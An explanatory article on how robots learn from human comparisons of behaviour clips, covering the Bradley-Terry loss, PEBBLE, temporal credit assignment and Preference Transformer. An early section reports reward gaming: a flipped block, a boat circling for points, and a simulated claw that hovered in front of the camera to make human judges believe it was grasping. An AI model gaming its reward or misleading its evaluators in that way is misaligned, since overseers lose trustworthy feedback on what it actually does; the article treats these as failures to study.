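# Credit assignment when robots learn from human comparisons of their behaviour

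## How does a robot learn from people comparing clips of its behaviour?

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains robots and other computer-controlled agents from comparisons of their behaviour. A person watches two short clips of the robot and picks the better one. After many such choices, a program fits a function that scores behaviour in line with them, and the robot practises until its behaviour scores well. Nobody has to write a formula for good behaviour or demonstrate the task.

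People judge whole clips, each of which may contain ten to sixty separate movements, but the training algorithm needs a number for every movement. Researchers call the problem of dividing each judgement among the movements temporal credit assignment. The basic method deals with it only indirectly, by fitting one scoring function to hundreds or thousands of comparisons and relying on differences between the clips to show which movements matter.

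### Reinforcement learning and its rewards

When a robot arm is learning to open a drawer, the arm and its surroundings are in some state at each moment: the position of the gripper, whether it is open or closed, and the position of the drawer handle. The robot then takes an action. *SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained one arm of a real robot on this task, with each action moving the gripper by at most 2 centimetres and setting it to open or close. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that selects an action in each state. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one attempt at the task, which in this experiment lasted 50 steps of about a second each.

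Reinforcement learning improves the policy by trial and error. It needs a reward, which is a number attached to each step, and it looks for the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given step onwards, with later rewards counting for a little less:

return at step t = r(t) + γ · r(t+1) + γ² · r(t+2) + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a common setting, a reward 50 steps in the future counts about 60% as much as an immediate one. An early movement towards the handle can therefore get credit when the drawer opens much later.

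The simplest reward an engineer can supply is 1 when the drawer is open and 0 otherwise, but an untrained arm almost never opens a drawer by accident, so it would have nothing to learn from. Engineers therefore write rewards that also reflect partial progress. For several simulated tasks, *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) used the negative sum of two distances, from gripper to object and from object to goal. These distances are readily available in a simulator, but in a real room they have to be measured. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) lists some of the equipment that other groups have installed to get a usable signal, including accelerometers to detect a door opening, thermal cameras to detect pouring, and motion capture to track objects.

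A hand-written reward can also have flaws that appear only after training. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* describes a stacking task in which the designers wanted a red block on top of a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face without stacking the blocks. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collect many such cases in *AI Finds A Way*. In one, an agent playing a boat-racing game found a lagoon where it could circle forever and hit the same three targets as they reappeared. It scored on average 20 percent more than human players without finishing the race. Lee and colleagues found the same problem in standard robotics benchmarks, where a simulated two-legged walker could earn the maximum score while walking on one leg.

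A person who sees the flipped block or the one-legged walk recognises at once that something is wrong. Recognising good behaviour is often easier than demonstrating it, especially on a machine with many joints and a body unlike a human one. But people can be fooled. Dharna and colleagues retell an early experiment with a simulated claw, where people judged from a single camera view whether the claw was holding an object. The claw learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues for depth. Learning from comparisons is an improvement on the formula for many tasks, but it can still fail when the person's view of the scene is misleading.

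### From answers to a reward function

A preference query shows the person two clips of equal length, A and B. The reward model is a neural network that takes a state and an action and outputs a number for that step. Write R(A) for the sum of these numbers over clip A, and R(B) for the sum over clip B. The Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians devised in the 1950s for ranking items from paired comparisons, turns the two sums into a probability:

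P(A preferred) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

Only the difference between the totals matters, much as the gap between two chess players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

Suppose the gripper reaches the drawer handle and starts to pull in clip A, but hovers off to one side in clip B. The current reward model gives the three steps of A the values 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9, a total of 1.4, and the three steps of B the values 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, a total of 0.5. The difference is 0.9, so the predicted probability that the person picks A is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.9)), or about 0.71.

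Training compares this prediction with the actual answer by means of the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −[ y(A) · ln P(A preferred) + y(B) · ln P(B preferred) ]

Here y(A) is 1 and y(B) is 0 if the person picked A, and the reverse if they picked B. The loss is −ln 0.71, about 0.34, if the person picks A and −ln 0.29, about 1.24, if they pick B. The training program adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss over all the answers collected so far. An adjustment that widened the gap between the totals from 0.9 to 2.0 would raise the predicted probability for A to 0.88 and lower the loss on an answer of "A" to 0.13.

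Many interfaces also accept the answer "equal". When a person chooses it, y(A) and y(B) are both 0.5, and the loss is lowest when the two totals match. If the person cannot compare the clips, the program usually discards the query.

Adding the same constant to every step's reward changes both totals equally and leaves every prediction unchanged, so people's answers do not determine where zero lies. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, therefore shifted and rescaled the learned rewards to a mean of zero and a constant spread before using them. They also assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time. This changes the prediction of 0.71 above to 0.69 and prevents any prediction from going above 0.95, so a single mistaken click cannot produce an enormous loss.

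### The training loop, online and offline

In the usual arrangement, fitting the reward model is one part of a cycle. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) breaks the cycle into four phases:

1. The robot acts under its current policy, and the program stores the trajectories.
2. The program cuts pairs of clips from those trajectories and asks the person to compare them.
3. The program refits the reward model to the answers.
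4. A reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy to raise its return under the new reward model, and the robot goes back to acting.

The cycle has to repeat because the clips change as the policy changes. Early clips of the drawer task show an arm flailing in the air. Comparisons of these clips can teach the reward model that being near the handle is better than being far from it, but almost nothing about how to pull. People can compare ways of pulling only once the arm regularly reaches the handle.

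Christiano and colleagues tried collecting all the answers at the start of training, rather than repeatedly during it, and got poor results. In the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of shots. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) cites a similar finding from three other Atari games, in which continued training against a frozen reward model eventually led to high predicted scores but low actual ones.

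Online methods keep collecting behaviour and answers during training, so somebody has to be available throughout. *SPLC* (2026), which concerns robots moving through crowds, gives this as the reason for the growing interest in offline methods, which learn from a fixed dataset of behaviour and a fixed set of answers. *PAWS* (2026), for example, reports results with only 50 or 500 comparisons drawn from stored data. In the Pong experiment, the policy kept acting after the answers stopped, and it drifted into behaviour that the answers had never covered. That result does not count directly against offline methods, because they don't collect behaviour of their own during training. They are limited instead by the dataset, which has to contain good enough behaviour in the first place.

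### From trajectory queries to deep networks

Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli introduced this question format in 2012 in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*. They proposed showing an expert two short runs that start from the same state, which they thought would be easier for people to assess than the much longer stretches of behaviour used in earlier work.

Their method assumed that the expert has a target policy in mind and prefers whichever run looks more like what that policy would have done. Instead of learning a reward, it used Bayesian inference to estimate the target policy's parameters from the expert's answers. This worked on all four test problems, which included balancing a pole on a cart and keeping a bicycle upright. On one of them, swinging a two-link robot up into a handstand, 25 randomly chosen queries were enough.

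These problems were small, though. The policies had 12 to 100 parameters and used hand-picked features, and the "expert" was a program that already had the target policy. The method also needed a simulator that could start a run from any chosen state, which is generally impossible with a physical robot.

Christiano and colleagues also used short clips, but they learned a reward function instead of a target policy, used deep neural networks for both the reward model and the policy, and had real people compare the clips. The clips started wherever the agent was at the time, so the two clips in a pair usually began from different states. This makes a comparison harder to interpret, since one clip may look better only because it began in a better position. The researchers tried to limit this problem with written instructions telling people to choose the clip "in which better things happen" and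 to judge only what they saw in each clip.

The clips lasted one to two seconds, and people took three to five seconds on average to answer. On eight simulated robotics tasks, learning from 700 answers worked nearly as well as reinforcement learning with the true reward, which the benchmark's designers had written. Learning from 1,400 answers by a scripted teacher, a program that answers according to the true reward, worked slightly better than using the true reward directly. The researchers suggest that the learned reward gave more credit to the behaviour that leads up to success. Depending on the task, a person's answer was 50% to 100% as useful as the scripted teacher's. On one task, though, human answers worked better, apparently because people had been told to favour a robot that stood upright.

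The results with human answers on these tasks come from single runs, and a member of the research team gave the answers for two of the eight tasks, so the exact ratios are somewhat uncertain. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 human answers per game. In Qbert, the agent trained on human answers failed to beat the first level, and the researchers suspected that short clips of the game are confusing to watch.

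The small amount of human effort attracted the most attention. People gave feedback on less than 1 percent of the agent's experience, and no experiment took more than about five hours of their time. The team also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 answers in under an hour, and it is not at all obvious how to write a reward for a backflip.

In a side experiment, "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" tested clips of a single step, which would remove the question of which moment mattered. The results were much worse for the same number of answers. With longer clips, the reward model learned more per clip but less per frame. People need some context to judge what they see, and a slightly longer clip takes them little extra time to watch. The ambiguity about individual steps therefore comes largely from asking questions that people can answer well.

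### PEBBLE

The 2017 method was inefficient in two ways. The policy was random at the start of training, so people first had to compare one aimless motion with another. The method also used on-policy reinforcement learning, in which the algorithm learns from the current policy's experience, then discards it and collects more. Christiano and colleagues chose this approach because the reward model changes throughout training, and an algorithm that uses only fresh experience works better with a changing reward. But it needs a great many steps in the environment, and Lee and colleagues argued that the extra steps also increase the burden on the person.

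PEBBLE, their method from 2021, addresses both problems and became the base for much of the online work that followed.

It begins with a phase of exploration in which nobody answers any questions. The robot earns an artificial reward for reaching states unlike the ones it has already visited. The aim is to maximise the entropy of the visited states, a measure of how widely and evenly they are spread. Exact entropy is too hard to compute here, so PEBBLE uses a stand-in:

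exploration reward for state s = log(distance from s to its k-th nearest neighbour among the stored states)

The reward is high when the gripper reaches a position far from all earlier ones and low when it returns to a position it has visited many times. After 10,000 steps of this, the policy has learned nothing about the task, but it moves the arm in varied and fairly coherent ways, so a person comparing two clips has something to judge.

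PEBBLE then selects pairs of clips for a person to compare where the reward model's prediction of the person's choice is uncertain. It fits the reward model to the answers with the Bradley-Terry loss. The reward model is an ensemble of three small networks, which makes the fitting more stable than with a single network. Each network outputs a value between −1 and 1 for each step.

The policy then learns with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm. Off-policy means that it can learn from experience that earlier versions of the policy collected. SAC keeps every step in a store called the replay buffer, as a record of the state, the action, the next state and the reward. From random samples of these records it trains a critic, a network Q(s, a) that estimates the return from taking action a in state s. The training pulls Q(s, a) towards the stored reward plus the discounted value of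 the next state:

Q(s, a) → r + γ · V(next state)

SAC then shifts the policy towards actions that the critic assigns high values, with a bonus for keeping some randomness so that the robot continues to explore.

When a robot reuses old experience, the rewards stored in the buffer come from earlier versions of the reward model. Suppose an early version gave 0.1 to a step in which the gripper touches the handle, and the version fitted after the next batch of answers gives 0.6 to the same step. The buffer would then hold 0.1 for the old record and 0.6 for a nearly identical new one, and the critic would train on both. To prevent this, PEBBLE recalculates all the stored rewards with the new model after every update. This takes some computing time but requires no further answers or robot movement. One new answer can therefore change the stored reward for every step the robot has ever taken, including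 those from the exploration phase.

#### Results and query budgets

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE on six manipulation tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, with a scripted teacher comparing the clips. Over ten runs per task, PEBBLE matched the success rate of SAC trained directly on the true reward. It also beat their updated version of the 2017 method on every task, even though that version received at least as many answers. They treat SAC with the true reward as an upper bound, as does much later work. It is a reasonable benchmark but not a strict limit, because the 2017 experiments slightly exceeded the equivalent score.

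This result required many answers. The budgets ran from 2,500 to 10,000 answers for closing a drawer, opening a window, opening a door and pressing a button, with each answer comparing two ten-step clips. They were 25,000 for opening a drawer and 50,000 for sweeping an object into a hole. People needed three to five seconds per answer in the 2017 experiments. At that rate, 2,500 answers would take two to three and a half hours, and 25,000 would take 21 to 35 hours. PEBBLE therefore showed that comparisons contain enough information to learn these skills, but not that a person could realistically supply enough of them for drawer opening. The experiments with human answers used at most 200 of them and involved simpler simulated bodies, not robot arms.

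How much each part of PEBBLE contributes to its performance is not fully settled. The experiment that tested the parts separately used only one task, a simulated four-legged robot learning to walk, with 1,400 answers. Relabelling the buffer improved performance significantly, and adding the exploration phase improved both the speed of learning and the final result. No matching test was done on manipulation, but *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark from the same group, provides some indirect evidence. It gave the exploration phase to both PEBBLE and its on-policy rival, and PEBBLE still did better in most settings, with especially large gains on the two manipulation tasks. This suggests that off-policy learning with relabelling matters a good deal for robot arms, apart from any benefit of the exploration phase. Both methods often did badly when the scripted teacher gave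 wrong answers.

### What later methods kept

Five years on, PEBBLE is more a foundation and a baseline for newer methods than a competitor to them. *PRIMT* (2025) builds every method it compares on PEBBLE, keeping the exploration phase, SAC and relabelling. *SENIOR* (2025) adds its own query selection and exploration rules to PEBBLE and to one other method. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) lists several more online methods: RUNE rewards exploration where the ensemble's networks disagree, RIME filters out answers that look wrong, and MTPL makes better use of the answer "equal".

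Cao and colleagues drop PEBBLE's exploration phase but keep SAC, the ensemble of three networks, the Bradley-Terry loss and the relabelling. They start from a rough reward that an engineer or a language model has written, and train the networks to output only a correction to it. They can skip exploration because the rough reward already steers the arm towards the object. In simulation, their versions learned faster than plain PEBBLE, as one would expect, since plain PEBBLE starts with no information about the task.

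Wu and colleagues replace the person with a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and compares the robot's behaviour with a written description of the task. A rough reward written by such a model guides the early exploration. They keep the Bradley-Terry loss, SAC and the cycle of acting, asking and fitting. Their method reached 86.4 percent success on simulated drawer opening, while PEBBLE, which they ran with a scripted teacher, ended at 10.0 percent.

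That figure probably reflects PEBBLE's need for a lot of answers on hard tasks, which its own budgets already implied, rather than a failure to reproduce the 2021 result. The conditions were very different. PEBBLE received 40 answers per 10,000 steps. If the run lasted a million steps, as the same team's other drawer-opening tests did, PEBBLE received 4,000 answers in total, less than a sixth of the smallest budget that Lee, Smith and Abbeel used for this task. The reward models also worked from camera images.

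The real robot arm learned to open the drawer after 18,200 steps and 720 comparisons, all made by the vision-language model. In the simulated tests, each "clip" was a single image, so it was clear which moment led to each answer. But single images lack the context that made longer clips much more informative for people in 2017.

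## Why does a comparison of two clips not say which moment mattered?

A person may prefer one clip to another because of a single moment, such as the gripper closing on an object, but the program receives only the choice. Training cannot recover that moment from a single answer, because the Bradley-Terry loss adds up the step rewards in each clip and compares only the totals. Two reward functions that credit different steps therefore fit the answer equally well if they give the same difference between the totals.

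### Every step in a clip gets the same push

Training follows the gradient of the loss, which measures how much the loss would change if each reward value changed slightly. Suppose the person prefers clip A, and let p be the probability that the reward model gave to that answer. The loss is −ln p, and p depends only on R(A) − R(B). Differentiating gives one value for all the steps of A and one for all the steps of B:

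gradient for any step of A = −(1 − p)

gradient for any step of B = +(1 − p)

To lower the loss, training pushes the reward for every step of A up and for every step of B down, all with the same strength. In the drawer example, the model predicted the person's choice with a probability of 0.71, so the push is 0.29 for each of the three steps in the preferred clip, whether the gripper was still approaching the handle or already pulling on it. If the person answers "equal", the strength becomes the gap between p and 0.5, but it is still the same for every step within a clip.

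In a smaller example, clip A consists of the steps reach, grasp, drop, and clip B consists of reach, miss, miss. The person prefers A, presumably because the gripper got hold of the object. One candidate reward function gives 2 to "grasp" and 0 to everything else, and another gives 2 to "drop" and 0 to everything else. Under both, A totals 2 and B totals 0, so both predict the person's answer with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or 0.881, and both have a loss of 0.127. The loss therefore can't distinguish them, even though a robot trained on the "drop" reward would learn to pick things up in order to drop them.

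*PAWS* describes the same ambiguity as a mismatch between training on totals and then using the values of single steps. Verma and Metcalf (2024), in *Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, argue that when there are few answers, the choice among the reward functions that fit them becomes arbitrary. A reward model can get the totals right for the clips people compared but divide them wrongly among the steps, and it then gives bad guidance on behaviour outside those clips.

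Another comparison can distinguish the two candidate rewards. In clip C, the robot reaches, grasps and holds, and the person prefers this clip to A. The "grasp" reward gives both clips a total of 2, so the predicted probability of the person's answer is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. The "drop" reward gives C a total of 0 and A a total of 2, which lowers the probability to 0.119 and raises the loss to 2.127.

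This rules out the "drop" reward for practical purposes, but it does not settle the matter. Other reward functions fit both answers better than the "grasp" reward does, and some of them fit equally well:

| Reward function (0 for all other steps) | Probability of "A over B" | Loss | Probability of "C over A" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grasp 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| drop 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.119 | 2.127 |
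| grasp 2, hold 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.881 | 0.127 |
| grasp 4, drop −2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.881 | 0.127 |

The reward functions in the last two rows both fit every comparison the person has made so far, but they would train very different robots. With "grasp 2, hold 2", the arm gets 2 for every step in which it keeps hold of the object, so it holds on. With "grasp 4, drop −2", an arm that grasps and holds gets 4 once and then nothing. An arm that repeatedly grasps and drops the object gets 2 per round, so after three rounds it has 6.

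An online method has some protection against this. If the robot learned to grasp and drop repeatedly, it would produce clips of that behaviour, and the person could then prefer a clip of steady holding. The "grasp 4, drop −2" reward would predict that preference very badly. An offline method has this protection only if its dataset already contains a clip of repeated grasping and dropping.

### How many comparisons together assign credit

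The push is uniform within one clip but not over several comparisons, because the same kind of step appears in both winning and losing clips. If all rewards start at zero, the model predicts every answer with probability 0.5, so every push has a strength of 0.5.

In the comparison of A with B, the pushes on "reach" cancel because it appears once in each clip. "Grasp" and "drop" each go up by 0.5, and "miss", which appears twice in the losing clip, goes down by 1. In the comparison of C with A, "reach" and "grasp" cancel, "hold" goes up by 0.5 and "drop" goes down by 0.5. Added together, the pushes leave "grasp" and "hold" at 0.5, "drop" at zero and "miss" at −1. The two answers about whole clips produce a sensible ranking of single steps only because "drop" appeared once in a winning clip and once in a losing one.

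A real robot arm almost never passes through exactly the same state twice, so counting identical steps would not work. A neural network can still link similar steps because it computes every step's reward from the same weights. When training raises or lowers the reward of one step, it changes those weights, which also changes the rewards of similar steps in other clips. If closing the gripper around the object is common in preferred clips and rare in rejected ones, the increases to its reward add up, while the increases and decreases for movements that are equally common in both largely cancel.

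Sharing weights can also make credit less precise. The arm moves only a little between neighbouring steps, so they look alike, and an update that raises the predicted reward for the grasp also raises it for the steps just before and after. And if the gripper is always low over the table when it grasps, a reward for grasping and a reward for being low can fit the answers equally well. Telling them apart requires clips in which the gripper does one without the other.

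### An exact version with linear regression

In a small enough problem, we can calculate exactly what a set of answers implies about each step. Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied problems with a finite number of states and actions and had the teacher compare whole trajectories. They represented each trajectory as a list of how many times each combination of state and action occurred. The total reward of a trajectory is then the sum of each count multiplied by the unknown reward for that combination.

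For each comparison, only the difference between the two lists matters. Call this difference x, the counts in one trajectory minus the counts in the other. The label y is +½ if the teacher prefers the first of these and −½ otherwise. Instead of the S-shaped Bradley-Terry curve, the theory assumes that the probability of a preference rises in a straight line with the difference in total reward. This turns credit assignment into Bayesian linear regression, whose best estimate of the rewards is:

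estimated rewards = M⁻¹ · (sum of y · x over all answers), where M = λI + (sum of x · xᵀ over all answers)

The matrix M records which combinations of steps the comparisons have tested so far. The term λI, with λ at least 1 and I the identity matrix, pulls the rewards towards zero where the answers provide no information.

Applied to the gripper example with λ = 1, the formula gives these estimates:

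| Step | After "A over B" | After "C over A" as well |
|---|---|---|
| reach | 0 | 0 |
| grasp | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| drop | 0.07 | −0.10 |
| miss | −0.14 | −0.20 |
| hold | 0 | 0.20 |

After one answer, the regression splits the credit evenly between "grasp" and "drop". After a second answer, it gives "drop" a negative value.

The Bayesian version also tracks how uncertain each estimate is, which a single neural network does not do. Leaving aside a common scale factor, the variance of the difference between the "grasp" and "drop" rewards is 2 before any answers. The answer "A over B" does not change it, because that comparison did not set the two steps against each other. "C over A" lowers it to 1.65. The variance for "reach" never changes.

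Novoseller and colleagues use this uncertainty to decide what the agent does next. Their algorithm randomly draws two sets of rewards that fit the answers so far, each paired with an estimate of how the environment responds to actions. It computes the best policy for each pair, runs both policies, and asks the teacher to compare the results. After the answer "A over B", some draws would assign a high reward to dropping and others to grasping. Policies computed from these different draws would behave differently, and the teacher's choice between them would help show which draw was wrong.

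They proved that with high probability the sampled rewards converge to the true ones in every respect that affects the choice of policy, and that the policies converge to the best one. The regret, which is the total reward lost compared with always following the best policy, eventually grows as S√(2AT log A) for S states, A actions and T steps. Because this grows with the square root of T, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. The ambiguity in a single comparison can therefore be overcome, at least in small problems where the assumptions hold.

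The experiments ran each algorithm 100 times on three small simulated problems, the largest of which had a grid of 100 states and three actions. The method performed nearly as well as an algorithm that received the true reward at every step, and it clearly beat an earlier preference-based method. Versions that replaced linear regression with Gaussian processes, which assume that similar states have similar rewards, often did best, although the proof does not cover them. These results don't show how many answers a robot arm would need. A list of counts for every possible arm position would be impossibly long, and nearly all of the counts would be zero.

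### What comparisons cannot determine

The linear version also shows exactly which features of the reward can't be learned from the answers. For trajectories of equal length, the entries of x always sum to zero, so adding a constant to every reward makes no difference. Something similar happens if the environment forces every policy to visit some state equally often on average. Novoseller and colleagues point out that neither gap affects the choice of policy when all attempts have the same length, because the unknown part of the reward changes every policy's expected total by the same amount.

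The constant does matter when attempts can end early. In Mountain Car, one of their test problems, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get up a hill. The true reward is −1 for every step until the car reaches the top, so the best policy is the fastest. Comparisons of whole attempts can show that faster is better, since a shorter attempt has a higher total. But if the attempts were cut into clips of equal length, every clip would have the same total, and a teacher who judged by the true reward would have no preference. A learned reward of +1 per step would fit these answers equally well, and it would teach the car to stay in the valley.

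Comparing two clips also can't determine the reward for a step they share. All three gripper clips begin with "reach", so the reward for reaching could be −10 without changing any of the predictions above. Comparing one of them with a clip in which the arm stays back would fix this, but a fixed dataset where every clip includes the reach has no such comparison. Unlike the constant, this gap can affect behaviour, because a policy that was free to stay back would do so if reaching had a reward of −10. The regression's pull towards zero, or the tendency of neural networks to give similar rewards to similar states, will usually prevent such an extreme value. However, that is a default assumption of the method, and none of the person's comparisons support it.

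### Flat rewards in one study, accurate rewards in another

Two groups have plotted learned rewards against the true ones at each step, and their results differ greatly on how much of this ambiguity remains in practice.

In *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a standard reward model offline on Meta-World tasks, with only 100 or 200 answers per task. On box-close, in which the arm must put the lid on a box, the learned reward was almost flat within each clip, while the true reward varied strongly. Policies trained on these learned rewards succeeded in 1.6 percent of attempts with 100 answers and 2.0 percent with 200.

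They also compared the distribution of rewards on a task in which the arm pulls a peg out of a socket. More than 40 percent of the steps had a true reward below 0.05, with a long tail of higher values for the steps near success. The standard model gave most steps a reward of about 0.4 to 0.5. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they match. It was 4.46 for the standard model and 0.48 for the group's own method, which uses an expert demonstration to weight the steps.

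The divergence is weaker evidence than the curves. A reward model could rank every step correctly and still have a poor divergence score if every value was off by the same amount. A histogram also doesn't show which steps received the high values. The missing tail is stronger evidence, since a constant offset alone could not remove it.

In the B-Pref benchmark, by contrast, Lee and colleagues found that the learned reward followed the true one fairly closely over time. They plotted both along trajectories from trained PEBBLE policies on all four of their tasks. Two tasks used simulated walking robots, and in the other two an arm pressed a button or swept an object into a hole. The curves differed in scale because the network's output had to lie between −1 and 1, but Lee and colleagues judged them "reasonably well-aligned", though they gave no number for the agreement.

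These findings are compatible because the conditions had little in common. On the arm tasks, PEBBLE was allowed 10,000 to 20,000 answers, at least fifty times as many as Gao and colleagues used, and its teacher never made a mistake. PEBBLE also learned online, so later comparisons covered the kind of behaviour that the trained policy produced, and the curves show the reward on only that behaviour. Gao and colleagues trained their reward model on random clips from a stored dataset, which came from the replay buffers of other learning robots.

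The number of answers is probably the most important difference. In many of a hundred random pairs, one clip will be better almost throughout, and a reward that is higher for everything in the better clip explains those answers well. To learn which moment mattered, the model needs pairs like C and A, which are alike except at that moment, and these may be rare in a small random sample. But neither study tracked the step-by-step rewards as the number of answers grew, and they plotted different tasks, so this explanation is untested.

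It is also unclear how much flat rewards hurt the policy. With the same standard reward model and 100 answers, Gao and colleagues got success rates of 92.4 percent on opening a drawer and 98.0 percent on pulling a lever. They did not plot the rewards for those tasks, so the results don't show whether the model assigned credit much better there or the policy could succeed without good credit for single steps.

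### Does training stop once the preferred clip scores higher?

Gao and colleagues blame the flat rewards on the Bradley-Terry loss. They argue that the model only has to score the preferred clip slightly higher than the other. Once the difference between the totals is positive, they say, the loss "stops pushing the two trajectories apart", so most states would end up with similar, average rewards.

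This is incorrect as stated. The strength of the push is 1 − p, which is 0.5 when the totals are equal and still 0.475 when the preferred clip leads by 0.1. It falls to 0.27 at a lead of 1, 0.12 at 2 and 0.007 at 5, but never reaches zero. If the reward model can fit all the answers, it can always lower the loss a little more by widening the gaps, until training ends or the network reaches a limit on its output.

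A reward model can fit a human's comparison almost perfectly while giving every step within a clip the same reward. The model predicts the human's choice from the difference between the two clips' total rewards, so a small difference at each step is enough. In B-Pref's arm tasks, for example, clips are 25 steps long. If the reward is 0.2 higher at every step of the preferred clip, which is a tenth of the range on a scale from −1 to 1, the totals differ by 5. The model then gives the human's choice a probability of 0.993, and further training on that comparison barely changes the rewards.

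Training harder or longer on the same answer would not solve this either, because each answer pushes all the steps of a clip equally. It would mostly widen the gap between the clips without showing which step deserved the credit. An answer that a flat reward predicts wrongly does break the flatness, because its 1 − p is above 0.5 and it dominates the next updates. B-Pref's reward models used the same loss and still produced rewards that varied in the right places, so the loss alone cannot explain the flat curves. A shortage of informative comparisons is a better explanation.

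### Would shorter clips help?

Clips of a single time step would remove the ambiguity, but they did badly in the 2017 experiments. Lee and colleagues got a similar result with PEBBLE when they varied the clip length on a simulated four-legged robot learning to walk. With ten runs for each length, longer clips led to better policies than single time steps did.

Longer clips may have an advantage because each answer covers more behaviour. A comparison of two single steps adjusts the learned reward at two points, while a comparison of two 50-step clips adjusts it at a hundred, and errors in individual steps can average out over many such answers. If so, longer clips help even when judging a single step is easy. PEBBLE instead attributes the advantage to the extra context in longer clips. Context may help a person, but it is a less likely explanation for this test, because the scripted teacher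 only added up the true rewards and PEBBLE's reward model scores each step separately, so neither used context.

At the other end of the range, Verma and Metcalf tested clips of 50 and 200 steps. Their method, Hindsight PRIOR, performed about the same at both lengths. One might expect this, since it separately estimates which states are important. More surprisingly, they report a similar trend for plain PEBBLE, which has no special means of dividing the credit among the steps.

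This is encouraging for the basic method, but the test conditions were favourable. A scripted teacher again gave the answers, and the benchmark's rewards reflect partial progress at each step, so the total reward over a long clip is still a good measure of how well the robot did. If success depended on one brief moment, another 150 uninformative steps might do more harm.

Long clips are also harder for a person to judge. Lee and colleagues showed their human trainers one-second videos in the PEBBLE experiments. Someone who watches for longer may forget the beginning, and B-Pref includes a scripted teacher that imitates this by giving each step 0.9 times the weight of the one after it. In a 25-step clip, the first step has about 8 percent of the weight of the last. In a 200-step clip, the final 30 steps would have about 96 percent of the total weight, but the standard loss would still push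 the predicted rewards at all 200 steps equally.

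## Can the reward model learn by itself which moments decided the answer?

The standard loss treats all the steps of a clip alike, even if the person chose because of a single moment. One remedy is to have the reward model learn a weight for each step from the same answers it uses to learn the rewards. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) introduced a widely used model of this kind. The model clearly beat the standard reward model on some simulated tasks, but later tests gave conflicting results, and there is little evidence that its weights identify the moments people cared about.

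### Two assumptions about how people judge

The standard model assumes that the reward for a step is Markovian, meaning it depends only on the state and action at that step, and that every step counts equally towards the clip's total. Kim and colleagues drop both assumptions.

A Markovian reward fails when judging behaviour correctly depends on what happened earlier. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example in which an agent must pick up a key before it enters a treasure zone. The state contains only the agent's position. Someone who watches the whole attempt knows whether the agent has the key, but a Markovian reward model has to give the treasure zone the same reward either way.

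Kim and colleagues question equal weights, citing psychological research suggesting that remarkable moments strongly influence people's judgements. They also cite an eye-tracking study in which video game players reacted more slowly and moved their eyes more in states that could lead to a large reward or penalty.

### A label on a bag of steps

Early and colleagues addressed the first assumption by borrowing from multiple instance learning, a branch of machine learning in which each label applies to a whole bag of items and the model must learn what each item contributed. They treated each trajectory as a bag and its steps as the items. A program labelled each trajectory with its total score, so this was not yet learning from human comparisons.

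Their model is a long short-term memory network (LSTM). It reads the steps in order and carries forward a hidden state h, a short list of numbers that summarises what has happened so far:

h(t+1) = δ(h(t), s(t), a(t))

predicted score = sum over all steps of R(s(t), a(t), h(t+1))

Training adjusts the reward function R and the update rule δ together to reduce the squared error in the predicted scores. In the key task, the learned hidden state separated moments when the agent had the key from moments when it did not.

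The researchers also compared several architectures. One predicted only the total score, and they calculated each step's reward afterwards as the change in the prediction when that step was added. In the key task, it had the lowest error on total scores, at 0.36, but its error on single steps was 0.010, hardly better than the 0.011 of a Markovian network. Their preferred architecture output a reward for every step and added these up. Its error on total scores was similar, at 0.39, but its error on single steps was only 0.001. Changing the architecture alone can greatly improve how a model divides the credit.

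Early and colleagues gave the hidden state to the policy as well as the reward model. Without this state, the policy cannot base the decision to fetch the key on whether the agent already has it. Agents that received the true reward but not the hidden state did poorly.

### How Preference Transformer weights the steps

Kim and colleagues used a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, and added step weights. In a clip of H steps, the reward r(t) depends on everything in the clip up to step t, while the weight w(t) depends on the whole clip. The clip's score is a weighted sum:

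score = w(1) · r(1) + w(2) · r(2) + … + w(H) · r(H)

The Bradley-Terry formula then turns the difference between two clips' scores into a probability, as before. If every weight were fixed at 1 and the rewards ignored the history, this would be the standard model.

The first part of the network is a causal transformer, which reads the states and actions in order. "Causal" means that its output for a step can depend on earlier steps but not later ones. For each step it produces a list of 256 numbers, x(t), that describes the clip so far.

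The second part, the preference attention layer, computes three things from each x(t): the reward r(t), which is a single number, and two further lists of numbers, a query q(t) and a key k(t). It multiplies the query of step i by the key of every step in the clip, and the softmax function turns the results into positive shares that add up to 1. Each step thus distributes one unit of attention over the whole clip, including later steps. The weight of step t is the average share that it receives:

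w(t) = (1/H) · sum over i of [ exp(q(i)·k(t)) / sum over j of exp(q(i)·k(j)) ]

The weights in a clip therefore add up to 1. Nobody marks the important steps. Training adjusts the queries, keys and rewards together to lower the usual loss on the answers.

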